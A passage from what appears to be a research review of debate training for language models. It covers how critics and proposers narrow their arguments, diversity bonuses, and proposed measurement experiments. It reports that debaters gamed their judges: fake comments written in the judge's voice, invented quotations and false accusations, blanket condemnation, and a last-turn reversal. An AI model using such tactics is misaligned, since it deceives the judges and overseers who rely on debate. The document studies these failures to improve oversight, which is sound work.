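The late critic shows why such a bonus invites gaming. With seven critiques in one group and one in another, its bonuses add up to 7/√7 + 1 ≈ 3.65. Using four strategies twice each would raise the total to 5.66, but phrasing the same objection so differently that the sorter counted eight strategies would raise it to 8.

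Hu and colleagues report better results with a similar idea. They train on eight solutions at a time, group the solutions by approach, and divide each solution's advantage by its group's size raised to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 1, a correct solution that shares its approach with six others gets a seventh of its usual weight. On AIME problems, they measured the share solved at least once in k attempts, averaged over k from 1 to 64. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.160 with their method, 0.116 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.131 before either kind of training.

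A model can solve more problems without using more approaches, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, two of the three bonuses also slightly raised the share of problems solved in 32 attempts, while the number of approaches fell. Hu and colleagues' stronger evidence is their comparison with published human methods. Their trained model found more of these methods than the starting model on four of the 20 problems and the same number on the other 16. On the geometry problem with five methods, it found all five. If training had no real effect, all four differences would favor the same model about one time in eight. The comparison also leaves out a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the weighting itself contributed.

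The weighting would need changes for debate. It shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so if six of eight losing critiques used the same bluff, each of the six would get only a sixth of the usual penalty. It also has no effect when the judge gives every critique the same score.

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid rewarding diversity. Their training program stores one correct example of each solution it has seen and regularly trains the model on all the stored examples with equal weight. A solution that the model found once then gets as much practice as one it finds constantly. This improved both accuracy and diversity for models of three sizes. It works partly because a program identifies the solutions, which leaves the model no sorter to fool. For critiques, people could check the stored examples, though only for a limited number of problems.

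### Arguments that never appear

The counts described here cover only the arguments a debater produced. d'Aliberti and colleagues could see how much a sample left out because they knew many of the valid solutions to their problems in advance. They took 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers nearly all the problems correctly. The Python problems have several hundred valid answers on average, but those responses contained between one and four different ones. Doubling the number of responses added less than one new answer on average.

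Estimates of how complete a sample is don't solve this problem, because they predict what the same debater would produce with more sampling, not what it could have argued. In the early sample of critiques, every strategy appears twice and none appears only once, so the formula that Wright and colleagues use puts the sample's completeness at 100%. That is a fair description of the early critic, which has only those four strategies, but the solution to the cubic may have a fifth weakness that the critic never attacks.

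Another model may supply some of the missing arguments. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different solutions, so mixing responses from two models covered more than either alone. Researchers could add objections from a second critic, an earlier checkpoint and human experts to the fixed list, then check which of them the trained critic never makes. Even a long list can have gaps. Kim and colleagues' five models together missed about a quarter of the arguments that a handful of human writers had made.

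## What trained debaters have been seen to argue

Researchers who train language models to debate have mostly described the models' arguments without counting them. Their descriptions suggest that critics come to rely on a few kinds of objection, which depend partly on the judge's weaknesses. The descriptions seldom show whether the critics raised a wider range of objections before training.

### Objections that trained debaters favour

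Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave early evidence that debate training can help a judge. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended opposite answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

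One reprinted debate suggests that the model may argue by formula. The debaters dispute whether a family in a story is travelling to colonise planets or to make money. Both open by claiming that the story states the motive explicitly, and both begin their replies by accusing the opponent of misinterpreting the character it quoted. One debate can't show how often the model replies this way. The model may also have picked up the habit before self-play, when it was trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.

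Kenton and colleagues had the proposer choose its own answers, which let them test whether debate improves those answers. On held-out maths problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as the proposer learned to fool the judge. The researchers consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

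Late in training, the critic used two main strategies. It pointed out the proposer's skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes won a few. When the solution is correct, the critic has no real flaw to report, and a complaint that wins one vote in eight earns more reward than one that wins none.

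The critic also rarely conceded by the end of training, though early on it had often admitted that a solution was correct, as its default prompt instructed. It developed the same habits under a second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic gets no reward for conceding, but a concession is useful to the judge because it suggests that the critic looked for a flaw and found none.

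It is harder to say whether the critic's range of objections narrowed, because "two main strategies" is a coarse description and the first could be split into several. For example, two of the objections to the cubic solution, that a condition was insufficient and that a value was unattainable, could both count as pointing out an unjustified claim.

A single debate reveals little about which arguments a debater can make. In one debate from about 60% of the way through training, the problem was to find every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, and the proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself about when a test for geometric sequences applies. The judge checked this and rejected it. The critic didn't raise the most debatable point in the solution, which is that at x = 1/4 the terms are −2,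 0 and 0, and some definitions don't allow a geometric sequence to have a ratio of zero. The critic may have been unable to make that objection, or it might have made it in the next sample.

Kenton and colleagues report how often the proposer trained without a critic used one tactic over the course of training. It inserted comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent, such as a remark that the opponent could find no flaws. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. A single tactic can therefore become nearly universal early in training, but these figures don't measure how many other tactics the proposer used.

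### Arguments that suit the judge

The critic's objections changed when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem on its own. Against this judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were almost all about transcription mistakes. A judge can confirm these by comparing two lines, which may be why the critic kept making them when the judge could barely reason.

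The researchers contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated before a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the proposer in the first and called the solution incorrect in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. Each setting had only one run.

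The proposer can improve under such a critic because it learns from differences in reward between its own solutions. Suppose harsh critiques lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, so training still favours them. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, but the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. The proposer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality or range of the critic's arguments.

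Another of their experiments suggests why all-purpose arguments spread. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the model learned faster but did worse on new problems, and the drop was much larger when it was rewarded for correct answers than when a judge gave the reward. They concluded that ways of fooling a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. If this is also true of critiques, training can reinforce an all-purpose objection on almost every problem, but it can reinforce an objection to a specific error only when the proposer makes that error.

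A critic may also find flaws that it can't persuade the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest the judge may be too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. An objection could therefore disappear from a critic's speeches because the judge ignores it, even though the critic can still find the flaw.

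### Strategies that training may not explain

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on a different form of debate. A prover breaks a claim about a reading passage into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover hardly learned anything, although Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the models converged on degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely moved from the starting model. In the main experiment, they trained for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, or about 20 times. They write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

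They measured the prover's movement by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between two models' strategies can't exceed the divergence between their whole texts:

Σ P(s) ln [P(s)/P₀(s)] ≤ Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here P₀ and π₀ belong to the starting model. A flat curve near zero does not rule out narrowing. If the early critic of the cubic solution turned into the narrow one, the left side would be ln 4 − 0.38 ≈ 1.01 nats. Spread over a 200-token speech, this is about 0.005 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a graph of the average per token. The reward of Guan and Hou's prover didn't improve either, which is stronger evidence that the prover didn't change. Its weaknesses, such as smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, probably came from the starting model.

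Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved the model's prompts without changing its weights. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, social proof, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in debates, the weaker half of each family dropped out, and a model wrote variants of the survivors. As a control, one family kept its worst prompts instead. Prompts competed for survival only within their own family, so no family could die out. The survival of all seven therefore doesn't show that they would have survived competition between families.

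Variety could still disappear within a family. In the run Reedi and colleagues illustrate, the deception family started with five instructions: exaggerate your qualifications, claim that everyone agrees, invent data, lie, and manipulate. By generation 5, the instructions to invent data and to lie were gone. By generation 20, all five prompts told the debater to present itself as a leading authority, and most also told it to stress a consensus. These are the techniques of the authority and social proof families, so the families had also become less distinct.

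The prompts look more diverse when measured by embedding distance. The average distance between them was 0.366, compared with 0.296 for prompts that a model generated without competition. But this measures the variety of instructions, not of speeches, and it includes prompts from every family. Prompt length may also contribute to the distance, since prompts in the rationality family grew from about 10 words to more than 200 in one run.

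### Better critiques without new strategies

A critic can improve by adopting new strategies or by carrying out its old ones better. An experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, helps distinguish the two. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and proof problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every pair. The researchers did no training, but imitated its effect by giving more weight to the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge.

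Adding a critic generally made the favoured solutions more accurate. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques added almost nothing on average, though the results were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Selection helped on five of the ten coding problems because the strongest critiques included a worked case in which the program fails. It reduced accuracy on another problem, where even the strongest critiques included no such case.

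One of the problems where it helped was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's formula was NM(NM + N − 1). A weak critique and a strong one both tested it on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. The weak critique also calculated the true value as 6, but dismissed the match as an accident. The strong one calculated it as 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge gave the proposer no chance of winning. The formula is wrong, but the true value is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other.

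Both critiques use the same strategy of testing a formula on a small case. Choosing the better critique helped but did not add a strategy, and the calculation that convinced the judge contained an error. A critic trained on such verdicts could win more often while its range of strategies stayed the same or shrank.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that extra critiques helped mostly when the judge's scores were averaged over them, and much less when only the strongest critique was used. Averaging depends on variety, because eight critiques that make the same objection give the judge little more information than one. Training that makes a critic's objections less varied could therefore remove a benefit that an untrained critic already provides.

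Kenton and colleagues found less value in untrained critics than Arcadia Alignment did. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions to each problem separately, while reinforcement learning can teach the proposer a trick that works on every problem and that a frozen critic can't learn to answer.

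### The missing measurement

Kenton and colleagues do not report token entropy or a count of strategies, nor do Guan and Hou. Reedi and colleagues recorded their debaters' token probabilities but measured diversity only for the prompts.

Researchers could fill this gap by saving perhaps six checkpoints from a debate run and having each one critique the same 200 solutions, half of them correct and half with a known flaw. The proposer's mistakes change during training, so if each checkpoint critiqued only solutions from its own stage of training, the objections might change only because the mistakes had.

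With 64 critiques per solution, the experiment would need 76,800 critiques. This is affordable, since Arcadia Alignment spent around $500 on about 52,500 calls to its debaters for a single question.

The researchers would then measure token entropy, semantic entropy over the main objections, embedding distance and the number of strategies, all on the same critiques. They would report token entropy separately for the private reasoning and the visible speech, along with the length of each. A sorter that isn't told which checkpoint wrote each critique would classify the critiques by strategy. People would check a sample of its classifications and judge which objections are sound.

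The proposer needs its own measurements, based on repeated solutions to the same problems. Kenton and colleagues note that when the roles share weights, learning in one may interfere with the other, so updates that improve the proposer could make the critic lose strategies.

One training run would not be enough, because a critic might settle on an objection by chance. The runs should also share the same settings. Kenton and colleagues' four debate runs differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, and a critic limited to 50 words may favour different objections from one limited to 150.

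Such an experiment would also show whether token entropy or the number of strategies falls first. Token entropy is useful as a warning only if it falls before strategies disappear, or at least early enough for developers to return to an earlier checkpoint. If the number of strategies fell first, or fell while token entropy held steady, developers would have to count strategies during training.

### Three explanations for a narrow repertoire

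Even a clear loss of strategies wouldn't prove that training had gone wrong. A critic may need only one good reply to each solution. If r(x, y) is the share of votes that critique y can expect to win against solution x, the critic's average reward on that solution is

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) ≤ max r(x, y)

The average reward of a mixture of critiques can't exceed the reward of the best single one, so always giving that critique is at least as good. More generally, in finite two-player zero-sum games where the players take turns and can see everything that has happened, each player has an optimal strategy that involves no randomness.

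This result doesn't cover games in which the players move at the same time. In the debates of Arnesen and colleagues, each side gave its opening speech without seeing the other's. An opponent could prepare for a predictable opening and beat it, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the best strategy in these debates may require some variety.

If narrowing is harmless, a critic's strategies should vary less on each solution but still vary widely across solutions with different flaws, because even a single reply has to fit the flaw. Harmless narrowing would not explain a critic that makes the same objection to all of these solutions.

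A critic with a high win rate may be exploiting the judge with an objection that wins whether or not the solution is wrong. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that is always right will rule for the critic in exactly half of the debates. If the critic instead wins 90% of debates about wrong solutions and 85% of those about correct ones, it wins 87.5% overall, but the verdicts are almost useless for telling which solutions are correct.

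The remaining explanation is that training has made useful objections too rare to recover. An objection with probability 0.001 appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight critiques. If one solution in 50 has the flaw it identifies, the objection will appear where it is needed in about one group in 6,300.

A simple model shows how a common but mediocre objection can crowd out a rare one that always works. Give each objection an adjustable score, and let its probability be proportional to the exponential of that score. An average policy-gradient update then changes the score of an objection by

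η · p · (r − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, p is the objection's probability, r is its average reward and r̄ is the average over all objections. On one type of flawed solution, suppose objection A has probability 0.001 and always wins. Objection B has probability 0.5 and wins 30% of the time, and objection C has the remaining probability and wins 10% of the time. The average reward is about 0.20. The score of A rises by 0.0008η and the score of B by 0.05η, about 60 times as much.

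If B reaches probability 0.9 while A is still at 0.001, the next average update makes A less likely. A's score is still rising, but B's rises much faster, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. With exact averages and unlimited training, A would eventually overtake B. A real run may end long before that, or never sample A. The model is crude because a real critic's objections share weights, so training on one can make another more or less likely.

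### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Test | One reply is enough | The critic exploits the judge | The critic has lost useful objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Critic rarely wins | Critic often wins | Critic rarely wins |
| Planted flaws that need a rare objection | Critic makes the objection | Critic makes its usual objection and often wins | Critic makes its usual objection and often loses |
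| Flawed solutions from early in training | Late critic finds the flaws that the early critic found | Late critic wins, often without naming the flaw | Late critic misses some of those flaws |

Researchers could plant a flaw by altering a correct solution so that only one kind of objection exposes the error. For the problem about the secretary's letters, they could write a solution that is sound except for assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. A critic that usually objects to skipped steps would have to recognise the missing cases instead. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no such test, although they wanted to study arguments with hidden flaws.

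Researchers also need to know whether the critic could ever make the objection. If it never could, training didn't remove the objection, even if a stronger model could make it easily. The fairest comparison is with the same critic at an early checkpoint.

Sampling alone is a weak test for rare objections. An objection with probability 0.001 has only a 6% chance of appearing among 64 critiques, and it takes about 3,000 critiques to raise that chance to 95%. Researchers can instead use Zhou and Li's two tests. One is to calculate the probability that each checkpoint assigns to the missing objection, in several wordings. The other is to give the critic the first few words of the objection and see whether it completes the rest.

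Kenton and colleagues ran debates between checkpoints, pairing each proposer with critics from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. But comparing checkpoints this close together could miss gradual forgetting, because a critic might lose a little of its range of arguments at each step and still do well against neighbouring checkpoints.

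Debates between checkpoints far apart in training would be a better test. Once the proposer stops making a certain error, the critic gets no more practice in exposing it, so a late critic might do worse than an early one against an early proposer. Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament in which every model debated every other, and summarised the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A single rating per model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the result of each pairing would be more useful for finding forgotten arguments.

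Win rates also need to be checked against the correct answers. A late critic may beat an early proposer because it has learned either to find more errors or to bluff.

More than one explanation may apply to the same critic. If a weak judge accepts bluffs, training reinforces them and sound objections become rarer. Having a stronger judge decide the same debates would help separate the two problems. The bluffs should start to lose, but a stronger judge can't restore objections the critic no longer makes.
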